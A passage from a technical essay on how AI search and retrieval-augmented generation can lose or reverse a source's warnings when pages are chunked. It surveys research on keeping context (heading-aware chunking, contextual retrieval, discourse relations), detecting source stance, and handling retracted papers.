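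In a small trial, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews, about half of them with the program's help. They found 50.4 percent of the true omissions when working without the program. In the reviews that used it, the clinicians and the program together found 79.0 percent. The clinicians themselves found 60.3 percent in those reviews, but that increase could be due to chance. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without the program. An automatic check of the edited summaries found similar reductions in omissions whether or not the program had been used. Apparently the clinicians didn't always add what it had shown them.

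### Which omissions matter

One objection to these studies is that a summary has to leave things out, so a missing sentence is not necessarily a fault.

In 16 records of hospital stays, GPT-5 labeled 574 sentences as important. The summaries had only 228 sentences in total, and although some summary sentences can cover several source sentences, 279 of the important ones were missing. Including them all would require longer summaries.

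A better test is whether putting the missing sentence back would change what a reader does or believes. Putting back the bus ride to the clinic would change neither. "Take it off at night" changes what the patient does at bedtime, and "only 29 were investigated" changes what a reader believes about climate change. The EBU and BBC used a similar standard. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines a significant issue as one that "could materially mislead the user".

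This test is stricter than asking whether a sentence is important. A page about dulaglutide might include a long, important section on how the drug works, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug could do without that section. A short remark about who shouldn't take it could matter far more.

Experts don't always agree on which omissions are important. When two clinicians labeled 15 conversations between doctors and patients, CARE missed an average of 6.7 percent of the omissions that one clinician considered important and 21.0 percent of those that the other did. The sample is tiny, but the gap shows how much the measured error can depend on who does the labeling.

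Whether a warning matters also depends on the reader. Most people who take ciprofloxacin don't have myasthenia gravis, so the warning about that disease doesn't apply to them. A summary for the average reader would leave it out, and the few people who have the disease would miss the sentence they needed most. A medical record is about one patient, so a clinician can judge which warnings apply. A search engine usually has no such record of the user, and someone with myasthenia gravis who searches for ciprofloxacin may not think to mention the disease.

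## Methods that keep a passage attached to its context

A summary can include a warning only if the model writing it received the warning. Engineers have several ways to make that more likely, from the simplest, copying a heading into the chunk of text below it, to the most elaborate, having a language model map how the passages relate to each other.

An invented page called "Caring for a cast-iron pan" shows the difference each method would make. Under the heading "Do not", the page lists three mistakes that make a pan rust: "soak the pan overnight", "wash it in the dishwasher" and "put it away damp". The next section, headed "Instead", says to wash the pan by hand, dry it at once and rub in a little oil. If someone asks a search system how to clean the pan, and the system has split the page just below "Do not", it could present the three mistakes as instructions. Something similar may have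 happened to the Utah page on seizures.

### Cutting pages at their headings

Many systems cut pages into chunks by length, for example every 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Heading-aware chunking cuts them where a new section starts. *Upgrade the Retriever First* (Mangla, 2026) describes a program that does this without a language model. It starts a new chunk at each heading and fills it with whole paragraphs, lists and tables, up to 1,500 characters. It merges any chunk of fewer than 100 characters with a neighboring one. It can also copy the section path, the chain of headings above a chunk, to the beginning of that chunk.

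For the list of mistakes, the path would be "Caring for a cast-iron pan > Do not". The list is about 70 characters long, so it would join a neighboring chunk, perhaps the one with the right advice. If the page described each mistake in a long paragraph, the section could fill two chunks, and only the copied path would show that the second chunk was about mistakes.

All this depends on recognizing the heading. Many web pages mark a heading such as "Do not" only with bold type, and a program that looks for heading codes would miss it. The chunking rules in *Web Retrieval-Aware Chunking (W-RAC) for Efficient and Cost-Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) allow for this by basing the hierarchy of headings on the content when the codes are unreliable. They also put the parent heading into the chunk of every subsection and forbid splitting a list of steps.

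Copying headings into chunks helps retrieval a little. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) tested whether the headings themselves matter or whether any extra words would work as well. In one condition, the chunks got headings from other text. The table shows results for Qasper, a set of questions about research papers. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right passages rank near the top.

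| Chunks | Score |
|---|---|
| Cut by length | 0.098 |
| Cut at headings, with the wrong headings copied in | 0.109 |
| Cut by length, with context written by a language model | 0.114 |
| Cut at headings | 0.117 |
| Cut at headings, with the right headings copied in | 0.125 |

On a Wikipedia collection, the wrong headings made no difference to the score and the right ones raised it by about 0.01. But search results can change a lot even when the score barely does. In *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes* (2026), removing the copied headings changed the top result for 86.9 percent of queries, though the new top result wasn't necessarily worse.

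Mangla's results are more mixed. On Qasper, cutting at headings found 7.5 percentage points more of the evidence than cutting by length. On FreshStack, a set of programming questions, cutting at headings did 3.1 points better than windows of 512 characters but 2.9 points worse than overlapping windows of 256 tokens. Copying the section path made no detectable difference when the search covered only one paper at a time. Mangla suggests that headings help most when they distinguish one document from another.

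If that's right, the heading "Do not" barely helps retrieval, because it could appear on thousands of pages about anything. It becomes useful when a model writes an answer from the chunk. Mangla's experiment couldn't show this benefit, because the model that answered the questions received only the retrieved source text, without the copied path. Developers can accidentally lose this benefit in the same way if their system uses a heading to find a chunk and then drops the heading. The system in Gupta and colleagues' patent similarly uses headings to score a passage but shows the passage without them.

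Passing the headings on to the answering model may make its answers less accurate. Mangla cites a 2026 study by Zerhoudi and colleagues in which adding such background information to the model's input mostly lowered accuracy.

### Rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone

The context can also go into the sentence itself. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, defined the task of rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense on its own. The new sentence must meet two conditions. People must be able to understand it without any other text, and it must have the same truth-conditional meaning as the original had in its context. (The truth-conditional meaning of a sentence is what would have to be the case for it to be true.)

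One example, from a Wikipedia article about soccer, is the sentence "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". The rewritten version replaces "Their" with "The Croatia national football team's" and adds "in the FIFA World Cup". Other edits complete a partial name, add a few words of background or delete a connecting word such as "therefore".

Crowdworkers handled about 13,000 Wikipedia sentences this way. In the training data, which made up most of the set, 31 percent of the sentences already stood alone, 60 percent did so after editing, and the workers gave up on the remaining 9 percent. The researchers then trained a language model on these examples, giving it the page title, the section headings and the paragraph around each sentence. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 examples and judged 67.5 percent of the model's rewrites correct and complete, compared with 78.5 percent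 of the human ones. The model mostly failed by leaving out a needed edit and rarely invented facts. The model dates from 2019, so a current one would presumably do much better.

In a study with 150 questions, raters preferred the rewritten sentence to the original by 730 votes to 426, and to the whole paragraph by 850 to 456. The remaining votes were for no preference. The preference over the whole paragraph is slightly worrying, because a paragraph usually includes more of the context.

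Under the definition, the first bullet on the pan page would have to become "Do not soak a cast-iron pan overnight", because without "Do not" it means the opposite. Every bullet would get its own "Do not", as in the lists that Mayo Clinic writes by hand, so the system could cut the page between any two sentences without losing the warning.

None of the six kinds of edit that Choi and colleagues list restores a negation, and their training sentences came from an encyclopedia, which has few lists of things to avoid. Given an item from such a list, a model that had learned only to fill in names might produce "Soak the cast-iron pan overnight", which is fluent and stands alone but is wrong, because the pan needs a quick wash by hand.

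The definition also has a gap, because it counts only the sentences *before* the one being rewritten as context. Suppose a baker writes that bread keeps longer in the refrigerator, then says in the next sentence that this is a myth because bread goes stale faster there. A rewrite of the first sentence could satisfy the definition and still repeat the myth. Deleting connecting words has a similar drawback. A "however" at the start of a sentence doesn't affect whether the sentence is true, but it shows readers that something came before it.

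Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, offer another way to decide whether a claim has enough context. They find human judgments on this too subjective, so they check whether the missing context would change a fact-checker's verdict. A language model rewrites the claim with as much context as it can. The system then searches for evidence on both versions and decides whether the evidence supports each one. If the verdicts differ, the original claim lacked important context.

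One example is the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", which leaves out that Smith expressed this support on a podcast about electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find that he opposes regulation of health care and call the claim false, although the source was right.

They also built a program called Claimify, which rewrites sentences as separate claims. It puts any context it infers in square brackets and discards a sentence if it can't determine what it means. In a test on answers from Microsoft Copilot, it got a good outcome for 80.6 percent of claims, compared with about 78 percent for each of three other programs.

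The verdict test works very well for some lost details, but not for a lost "Do not", because it requires the full version to imply the short one. "Do not soak the pan" doesn't imply "Soak the pan". A separate check of whether the source supports each claim should catch that error. Of Claimify's claims, 99.0 percent passed this check, compared with 89.1 percent for the weakest program.

Lists are also a known difficulty. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a bullet that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be a recommendation or something a company has already done. The line above the list would show which is meant, but in a long list that line may be too far above the bullet for the program to receive it.

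### Adding a description of the document to each chunk

Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a 2024 engineering post, describes a way to add context to each chunk of a document. A language model receives the whole document and one chunk, and writes 50 to 100 tokens about how the chunk fits in. The system puts this text in front of the chunk before computing the embedding and building the BM25 index.

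In Anthropic's example, the chunk contains the words "the company's revenue grew by 3%" but not the company's name or the period. The description adds that the chunk comes from a financial filing about ACME Corp's second quarter of 2023.

In Anthropic's tests, the share of relevant material missing from the top 20 chunks fell from 5.7 to 3.7 percent when the embeddings included the descriptions. Adding BM25 lowered it to 2.9 percent, and then adding a reranker lowered it to 1.9 percent. Only the first drop seems to isolate the effect of the descriptions, because BM25 and reranking improve retrieval even without them. The descriptions cost $1.02 per million tokens of documents, which is about 125 documents of 8,000 tokens each. This assumes that the system stores each document between calls, which avoids paying full price for it with every chunk.

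Mangla tested a cheaper version. The model gets the chunk, its section path and a summary of the previous chunk, and returns a title, a summary, keywords and a few questions that the chunk answers. The table shows the difference between this version and the alternative in percentage points, and positive numbers mean this version did better. For Qasper, the difference is in how much of the evidence was found. For FreshStack, it is in how much of the retrieved text came from the right sections.

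| Mangla's version compared with | Retriever | Qasper | FreshStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied headings | BM25 and a small embedding model | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| Contextual retrieval | BM25 and a small embedding model | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Copied headings | The same, plus a reranker | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Contextual retrieval | The same, plus a reranker | +0.3 | +0.9 |

Subtracting the scores puts contextual retrieval about 3.4 points ahead of copied headings on Qasper with the basic retriever, but only 0.1 points ahead with the reranker. Contextual retrieval also sent the model 5.8 to 8.7 times as much text as Mangla's version. Mangla recommends paying for a better retriever first and adding the headings, which are free. That seems right if the only goal is to find the correct passage.

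A description protects the list of mistakes only if it identifies them as mistakes, as in "This chunk is from a guide to cast-iron pans and lists mistakes that cause rust". "This chunk is from a guide to cast-iron pans and covers washing and storage" would help a search engine just as much, but it would make the mistakes look like the guide's instructions, when the guide recommends washing by hand and drying at once. In its prompt, Anthropic asks the model for context "for the purposes of improving search retrieval", which doesn't particularly favor the first version. Developers can change the prompt, but they would also have to give the description to the model that writes the answer. Anthropic suggests trying this, with the description clearly separated from the chunk.

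### Extracting separate passages together

The methods so far add something to a chunk. Another method keeps several pieces of the same page together. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese search company Baidu does this in its AI search.

Their first extractor marks runs of words that contribute to the answer, so it works best when everything useful is in one place. The second selects from a numbered list of the document's segments, so it can combine parts that are far apart, such as a heading and a table with two paragraphs between them. The third decides whether to keep all, part or none of each document, then puts the pieces from all the documents in order.

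The table shows how each step changed the answers. A language model judged whether each answer passed. The human figure is the percentage of questions on which raters preferred the new answer minus the percentage on which they preferred the old one.

| Change | Answers that passed | Human preference |
|---|---|---|
| From no extraction to unbroken passages | +4.1 points | +8.9% |
| From unbroken passages to separate ones | +2.2 points | +2.0% |
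| From separate steps for extracting and organizing to one model for both | +1.5 points | +2.8% |

Removing irrelevant text produced most of the benefit, and combining distant passages added a bit more. Zhong and colleagues attribute the last gain to the order of the steps. An extractor that works on one document at a time may discard a line that seems unimportant, and the organizing step can't recover it.

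The heading "Do not" could seem unimportant because it is only two words long and doesn't mention pans. For a question about cleaning, a good extractor would probably take the "Instead" section and skip the mistakes, which would be fine. It might also take the heading, the bullets and the right advice together, which would be better. Taking the bullets alone would be bad. Zhong and colleagues require the selected text to preserve the "meaning, attribution, and qualifying conditions" of its source, but they don't report separately how often it does.

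### Nucleus, satellite and relation

The methods so far all rely on where text is on the page. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out in the late 1980s, instead describes how pieces of text relate to each other. It divides a text into small units, usually clauses, and links them with discourse relations, which are the roles one unit plays towards another, such as contrast, condition or evidence.

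In most relations, one unit is the nucleus, which has the main information, and the other is the satellite, which supports it. In "You can put the pan in the oven if its handle is metal", the nucleus is "You can put the pan in the oven", the satellite is "if its handle is metal", and the relation is Condition. Some relations, such as a sequence of steps, can have two nuclei. Linked units combine into larger ones until a single tree covers the whole text.

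A summary that keeps a text's nuclei and cuts its satellites can easily lose a frame. Without its satellite, the sentence about the oven would no longer be limited to pans with metal handles, and a reader who followed it could burn a wooden one. The loss is worse with attribution. In "Some cooks believe that soap ruins cast iron", the nucleus is the claim that soap ruins cast iron, which is false because a little soap does no harm. Only the satellite, "Some cooks believe", shows that the writer isn't making the claim. The tree is useful to a language model only if the model also gets the label on each link.

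### How Disco-RAG uses discourse relations

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Disco-RAG*, added these labels to RAG. Their system works in five steps:

1. The retriever finds the ten chunks most similar to the question. Each has 256 tokens.
2. A language model has already divided every chunk into units and built an RST tree for it, choosing from 24 relations.
3. The model receives all ten chunks at once and labels every ordered pair. One chunk may support, contradict, specify or replace another, for example, or the two may be unrelated. Ten chunks make 90 pairs, and the labels form a graph.
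4. From the question, the chunks, the trees and the graph, the model writes a one-paragraph plan for the answer.
5. A model writes the answer from the chunks, the trees, the graph and the plan.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about vitamin D and flu. One chunk mentions a 12 percent lower incidence of flu, and another reports no significant overall effect. The lower incidence holds only under certain conditions, such as among adults who lack vitamin D in winter. Standard RAG doesn't account for these conditions and gives the wrong answer that vitamin D reduces the risk of flu. With the relations marked, the model's answer is that vitamin D isn't broadly effective but may help people who lack it.

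They also show an answer that standard RAG got wrong. Asked whether Pluto is a planet, it replied that Pluto is the ninth planet, but astronomers have classified it as a dwarf planet since 2006. The chunk behind this answer said only that Pluto "was long regarded" as a planet. The other two chunks the model received explained the new classification, but it didn't use them. Disco-RAG marked the contrast between the chunks and answered correctly.

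The main test was Loong, which has questions about sets of long documents. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, graded the answers from 0 to 100. All the systems in the table used Llama 3.3 70B.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 49.33 |
| Standard RAG, with connecting words such as "however" marked between chunks | 50.41 |
| Standard RAG, with an ordinary plan | 51.38 |
| Disco-RAG without the trees | 56.22 |
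| Disco-RAG without the graph | 57.10 |
| Disco-RAG without the plan | 59.75 |
| Complete Disco-RAG | 62.07 |

Removing the trees lowered the score most, by almost six points. The gain over standard RAG was much larger for the longest sets of documents (from 35.61 to 54.62) than for the shortest (from 62.78 to 71.00). On a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, the share of exact matches rose less, from 38.2 to 42.0 percent.

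When Liu and colleagues mislabeled some of the relations in the trees by shuffling them, the score fell to 55.48, slightly lower than with no trees. They ran each setting only once, so the difference between those two scores may be due to chance. The model's own labels are far from reliable. On a standard set of texts with expert-made trees, it scored 58.6 out of 100 for relations, close to the 60.0 of a program trained for the task. In a small check, people found 72 percent of the model's trees acceptable.

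Disco-RAG needs one model call per chunk in advance to build the trees, then two extra calls per question, one for the graph and one for the plan. A small model can handle these steps. When an eight-billion-parameter Llama produced the trees, graph and plan, and the large model wrote only the answer, the score was 60.52.

If "Do not" and the bullets below it are in the same chunk, the model would probably interpret them correctly with or without a Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) tree. RST isn't much help with this layout, because "Do not" isn't a complete unit and none of the 24 relations means "this is forbidden".

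If the system has cut the page below the heading and hasn't retrieved the heading, Disco-RAG can't restore it, because the graph links only the ten retrieved chunks. At best, the retriever also finds the "Instead" section, and the graph marks that it contradicts the list of mistakes. The graph would then indicate that one of the two chunks must be wrong, but the answering model would have to rely on its general knowledge to choose hand washing.

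### Tests of answer quality don't count reversals

None of these studies reports how often an answer reversed the meaning of its source. They measure whether the system found the right passage or how good the answer was overall, and some of these measures would barely change if a passage lost its framing. In Mangla's Qasper test, a paragraph counts as found if the retrieved text contains at least half of its five-word sequences. A system could cut off the last third of a paragraph, including an "unless" or a "but this is a myth", and still get full credit. Scores based on shared words have the same weakness, since an answer missing only "Do not" shares nearly all its words with the right one.

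The closest thing to a count of reversals is a small human evaluation of Disco-RAG. Three graduate students rated summaries of 15 scientific articles for faithfulness, from 1 to 3. A faithful summary could not contradict the source, exaggerate its findings or leave out qualifications that change the meaning. Disco-RAG averaged 2.53, standard RAG 1.67 and human-written summaries 2.88. The gap between Disco-RAG and standard RAG is encouraging because it is large for such a short scale. But the rating combines lost qualifications with invented claims, so it doesn't show which became rarer.

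Researchers could test each method directly by running the four versions of the wool-washing page through it and counting the reversals. Until someone does, a higher answer-quality score is only weak evidence that a method prevents reversals.

### Giving the model the whole page

All these methods repair damage caused by cutting up the page, so an obvious alternative is to keep the page whole. Anthropic recommends this for collections of fewer than 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, because a developer can put all the documents into the prompt and skip retrieval. The web is too big for that, but a search engine could use chunks to find the best pages and then give the model those pages in full.

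The cost seems manageable. If an answer draws on eight pages of 2,000 tokens each, the model has to process 16,000 tokens, roughly six times as many as in Disco-RAG's ten chunks. Anthropic says that storing frequently used text between calls can reduce the price by up to 90 percent.

The evidence on reliability is less favorable, though it's old. Liu and colleagues also gave their models the complete documents. With 10,000 to 50,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.3 70B scored 59.54 on Loong, compared with 62.78 for standard RAG. With 200,000 to 250,000 tokens, both methods did badly, scoring 32.21 with complete documents and 35.61 with standard RAG. Summaries written from whole articles also got the lowest rating for faithfulness, 1.45 out of 3, so giving the model every qualification evidently didn't make it include them.

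One exception was questions that required a chain of reasoning over the shorter document sets. On these, the model scored 70.31 when given the complete text, compared with 68.30 using Disco-RAG and 66.48 using standard RAG.

These figures come from models released in 2024, and even the shortest document sets were far longer than one web page. The figures are therefore little evidence of whether a leading model of late 2026 would overlook a heading on a 500-word page. For a page as short as the one about the pan, giving the model the whole text is probably both the cheapest and the safest choice, because the model then receives "Do not", the three mistakes and the right advice together and in order. Baidu's system already has the option of keeping a document whole.

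Even a model that reads the whole page could leave a warning out of its answer, so a check like CARE would remain useful. Featured snippets and spoken answers would still have little room, and a system that copies the list of mistakes would still have to copy "Do not" along with it.

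## Methods that detect whether a source endorses what it describes

Keeping "Do not" next to a list of mistakes only helps if the system recognizes that the page advises against them. Some researchers have made this a separate step, in which a program determines the source stance before a model writes its answer. The source stance is whether the document endorses a claim, rejects it or only reports it.

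Each label applies to one claim in one source, because a page can endorse some claims and reject others. The invented page about cast-iron pans endorses washing a pan by hand and rejects soaking it overnight. An article about cooks who argue over soap might only report both views. A system with these labels could assert what its source endorses, deny what the source rejects, and say who made a claim that the source only reports.

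A source's stance on a claim is different from its reliability. A search engine that uses only reliable sites can still present a claim as a hospital's advice when the hospital's page rejects it.

### Assigning the label

An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and estimates how likely the passage is to support the claim, contradict it, or do neither. Developers can treat these results as "endorses", "rejects" and "reports", but "neither" also covers passages unrelated to the claim, such as a passage about parking when the claim is about bread. The program therefore also has to check that the passage mentions the claim.

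Suppose an article opens with the false claim "Bread stays fresh longer in the refrigerator" and continues, "It's a myth. Chilled bread goes stale faster, so use a bread box." The table uses invented numbers to show what an entailment model might compute for that claim.

| Text the model receives | Supports the claim | Contradicts it | Neither | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opening sentence only | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Endorses (wrong, since the article rejects the claim) |
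| The rest of the article only | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.07 | Rejects |
| The whole article | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.03 | Rejects |

No model could label the opening sentence correctly without the surrounding text, so stance detection depends on the chunking methods that keep a passage with its context.

Developers can also prompt a language model to identify whether the author endorses, rejects or only reports the claim, and which words show this. The model can then take into account the title and a refutation several paragraphs later. This usually requires an extra model call, and older models often confused use and mention when researchers prompted them directly.

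### Helpful and harmful pages at TREC

Search researchers were working on stance before AI Overviews existed. The Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, organizes shared tests of search systems, and its Health Misinformation Track ran for the third time in 2021. One of that year's 50 questions was "Should I apply ice to a burn?" (The answer is no. Cool running water is better.)

Human assessors judged whether each page was useful, credible, and supportive or discouraging of the treatment. They made the last judgment without consulting the official answer. In *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, Clarke, Maistro and Smucker explain that the organizers combined these judgments to rate how helpful or harmful each page was. A page that warned against a useless treatment counted as helpful, so a good system should find cautionary sources too. The organizers considered a page most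 harmful if it was wrong and highly credible.

The table shows how closely several rankings matched an ideal list of helpful pages and an ideal list of harmful ones. A good system scores high on the first and low on the second.

| System | Match with helpful pages | Match with harmful pages |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| BM25, searching only a collection chosen for credibility | 0.164 | 0.123 |
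| Separate models for usefulness, stance and credibility | 0.137 | 0.095 |
| BM25 reranked by a medical language model | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| Best systems that had the official answer | about 0.298 | about 0.040 |

Choosing credible sites helped, but much less than knowing the answer. For the best systems, people rewrote each question to agree with the official answer, and a model then moved pages up or down according to their stance. Ordinary search engines don't have people to rewrite questions this way. However, a search engine can avoid reversing a source's advice by identifying what the source recommends, which is easier than determining whether the advice is correct. For example, it can detect whether a page recommends ice for burns without having to establish that cool water is the right treatment and ice is not.

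The organizers used the uncleaned version of a large collection of web pages because cleaning often removed section headings and other important material. It could remove a heading such as "Do not" before any search system processed the page.

### Training embeddings to find one side

Ordinary embeddings barely distinguish a claim from its denial, so they are poor at finding pages that reject something. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) trained three embedding models to make this distinction better. Each query combined a claim with an instruction to find arguments for or against it. A result that addressed the right claim but took the wrong side counted as a stance error.

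Training on pairs of opposing arguments reduced stance errors, or results that took the wrong side, from 39.7 to 2 percent of the results from the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. But on another test set, the share of results that took the right side of the wrong claim rose from 5.6 to 12.9 percent. For example, someone looking for arguments against opening a library on Sundays might get arguments against a new parking lot.

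To correct this, the researchers added off-topic arguments to the training data. They also had a language model rewrite some arguments so that they accepted the same facts but drew the opposite conclusion. For example, "Students are free on Sundays, so they would use the library" might become "Students are free on Sundays, but they wouldn't use the library". With both changes, 84.5 percent of Qwen's results on a further test set were right, and the share that addressed the wrong claim fell from 11.7 to 7.8 percent. The other two models did less well, and for one of them, adding only the off-topic arguments raised stance errors from 17.5 to 31.4 percent.

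A standard reranker can also undo the training. When the researchers applied one to the trained model's results, stance errors rose from 2 to 35.3 percent. Adding BM25 helped with rare medical terms but also increased stance errors, because it matches words regardless of stance.

A search engine could use such a model to run two searches, one for pages in favor of an act and one for pages against it. A debunking article should turn up in the second. The rewritten arguments are a bit like debunking articles, because they repeat much of what they oppose. But Sparacino and colleagues worked with arguments that take one side throughout. A page that describes a dangerous craze for six paragraphs and condemns it in the seventh would probably be harder for the model to handle.

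### Keeping passages for and against a claim

Many systems that check an answer only look for support. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, collect the passages that contradict each claim as well. An entailment model gives every retrieved passage $r$ a support score $p^+$ and a contradiction score $p^-$ for the claim $c$. The system then keeps two sets:

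$$E^+(c)=\{r: p^+(c,r)\ge t^+\},\qquad E^-(c)=\{r: p^-(c,r)\ge t^-\}$$

The program sets the thresholds $t^+$ and $t^-$ using example claims for which people have marked the right passages. To set $t^+$, it takes the highest score among the supporting passages of each example and sorts these scores from high to low. With 19 examples and a target of 90 percent, the threshold is the 18th score. The program sets $t^-$ in the same way. For a new claim, each set has at least a 90 percent chance of including a right passage. This guarantee assumes that the retriever found such a passage and that the new claim resembles the examples.

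The main test used VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with different versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph. One claim is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by February 10, 2020. One version of the paragraph gives 40,625 cases and supports the claim, while another gives 40,627 and contradicts it. With a 90 percent target, the system kept a supporting passage for 92.1 percent of the claims that had one and a contradicting passage for 92.9 percent.

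To reach that target, the system had to accept weak evidence. A passage needed a support score of about 0.08 to enter the support set, and on average only 44.5 percent of the passages in that set supported the claim. On FEVER, another fact-checking collection, both success rates fell below the target, to 83.3 and 81.5 percent.

The system also gives a verdict on each claim. If both sets contain passages, the set with the highest-scoring passage determines the verdict. On FEVER, 80.2 percent of the verdicts were right, compared with 57.7 percent for a version that looked only for support. In a small trial with live retrieval, however, the system labeled 54.5 percent of the claims without supporting passages "supported", and it never withheld judgment on the 142 claims for which the retriever had found no evidence either way.

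The bread article shows how splitting a cautionary source could produce the wrong verdict. If the article stays whole, its support score of 0.04 is too low for the support set, and the system correctly lists it as evidence against the claim. If the system cuts the article after the opening sentence, one piece goes into each set. The highest support score, 0.98, exceeds the highest contradiction score, 0.90, so the system labels the article's false claim about refrigerators as supported, although the article tells people to use a bread box. Showing both sets would be safer than showing only the verdict, because a reader would at least notice the conflict.

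### Balancing the evidence

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) address a different problem, in which someone floods a collection with accurate documents that all argue for the same side. Their program labels the top 20 results as for, against or neutral, then gives the language model two documents for, two against and one neutral. If it can't fill a category, it searches down to the 50th result. It also instructs the model to weigh both sides.

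They tested it on 210 controversial questions, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the answers. A score of +1 means every answer supported the proposal in the question, −1 means every answer opposed it, and 0 means the answers were balanced overall. The table shows the scores when the added documents averaged 18.9 percent of the argumentative documents on each topic.

| What the model received | Added documents in favor | Added documents against |
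|---|---|---|
| Top five results | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five results and the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced documents | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balanced documents and the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Choosing different documents had a much larger effect than the instruction alone. The labels come from a small model that the researchers trained first on entailment and then on stance. On a graphics card, labeling 20 documents took 89 milliseconds, about 1.5 percent of the time needed to write an answer.

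The program would probably label a debunking article "against" correctly, but a fixed quota makes little sense for a question with a settled answer. If someone asks whether to put ice on a burn, the program would go as far as the 50th result to find two pages in favor, although the correct treatment is cool running water. It would also limit the model to two of the many pages that warn against ice, unless the program ran out of other pages. Yang and colleagues designed the method for questions without an accepted answer and tested it only on those. A search engine would first have to determine whether a question has an accepted answer.

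### Test documents that never admit a claim is false

Tests of how models handle conflicting sources can leave out cautionary sources. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRQA, a benchmark of 568 questions about invented business facts, such as how much a grocery chain reduced its food waste. Each question comes with one correct document and several others that contain a false answer, an outdated answer or no answer. The best of the small models tested answered 21.5 percent of questions correctly with five documents and 13.0 percent with ten.

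The documents with false answers contain mild hedges such as "last I heard", but by design they never identify the answer as wrong. The instructions for the model that checked these documents also mention this requirement, but the printed rule for passing a document includes only the other two: the false answer must differ from the true one and sound plausible.

DRQA's categories for misleading documents don't cover a document that repeats a false figure in order to correct it, such as a memo that correctly says "Last week's email gave 15 percent, which is wrong. The figure is 8 percent." Leaving out such memos makes sense if the aim is to test whether a model can choose between sources that all sound sincere, because the memo states which figure is right. But in the incidents with search answers, the source often did say that something was wrong or dangerous, and the system missed it. A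 model could do well on DRQA and still take 15 percent from the memo.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on pages from the TREC collection, which does include cautionary sources. Deliberately misleading pages made the answers much less accurate, but the models could stay accurate if they also received helpful pages. Pages that recommend good treatments and pages that warn against bad ones both count as helpful, so this result doesn't show how well models handle warnings alone. Researchers could separate the two kinds fairly easily, since half of the 2021 questions are about treatments that don't help.

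### Retracted papers

Analyzing a passage can't reveal a warning that appears only elsewhere. When a journal retracts a paper because its results are unreliable, the warning is in the journal's notice or in a database, and copies of the original text can stay online without any sign of it. An entailment model would correctly classify the passage as endorsing the paper's conclusion, even though the paper has been retracted.

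Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o used a retracted paper in 74 answers and recognized a retraction in 46. Grok 3 used one in 69 answers and recognized a retraction in 32. DeepSeek used only one, without mentioning that it was retracted, but its low count doesn't indicate caution, because it made up references in 82 answers. The questions practically asked for the retracted papers, so the chatbots' mistake was presenting them without a warning.

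Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked more natural questions, starting with a request for an overview of a topic. They tested nine free tools in the summer of 2025 on 15 retracted papers. In the overviews and lists of relevant articles, Microsoft Copilot included two of the papers without a warning, and SciSpace, a tool made for researchers, included eight. The full set of five questions also asked whether and why the paper had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. None of the three research tools did this for any paper. The researchers suggest that some of these tools rely on databases that aren't regularly updated with new retractions.

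A larger model wouldn't necessarily solve this, since a journal can retract a paper after the model's training ends. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three models without internet access on 161 well-known retracted papers. The models wrongly classified 82 to 88 percent of these papers as not retracted. They produced only 55 false reports of a retraction among 34,070 sound papers.

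A search system could catch retracted papers by checking every paper against Retraction Watch's public database before citing it, and again when it updates its index. The check requires only a correct match between the paper and its record, not a language model. It would also need to cover web pages that cite the paper, because a health site may repeat a conclusion long after the journal has withdrawn the paper. The database can't show whether such a page is still right, which depends on the page's other evidence.

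### What a stance filter could hide

The simplest use of stance labels is to filter out pages, but this could easily remove the wrong ones. A parent who asks about the penny challenge, a dangerous stunt, needs a page that describes it and warns against it. A filter that drops every page describing a dangerous act would hide that warning, and the system might then refuse to answer a reasonable question. If the filter missed pages that recommend the act because they don't mention danger, it could also leave only those pages.

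Better labels would help, but even a fairly accurate classifier makes a lot of mistakes over many questions. Yang and colleagues built one that labeled about 90 percent of the added documents correctly, but it mislabeled at least one of the five selected documents for 30.5 percent of the questions in one test and 23.3 percent in the other. In most of its mistakes, it confused "for" with "against", which can turn a warning into a recommendation.

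The system was much better at recognizing neutral documents, but these came from Wikipedia and probably looked quite different from the arguments. A news report about a craze is harder to classify because it may describe the act neutrally for most of its length. If the system labels the report "endorses", the answer may repeat the instructions as advice. If it labels the report "rejects", the answer may attribute to the reporter an opinion she never gave.

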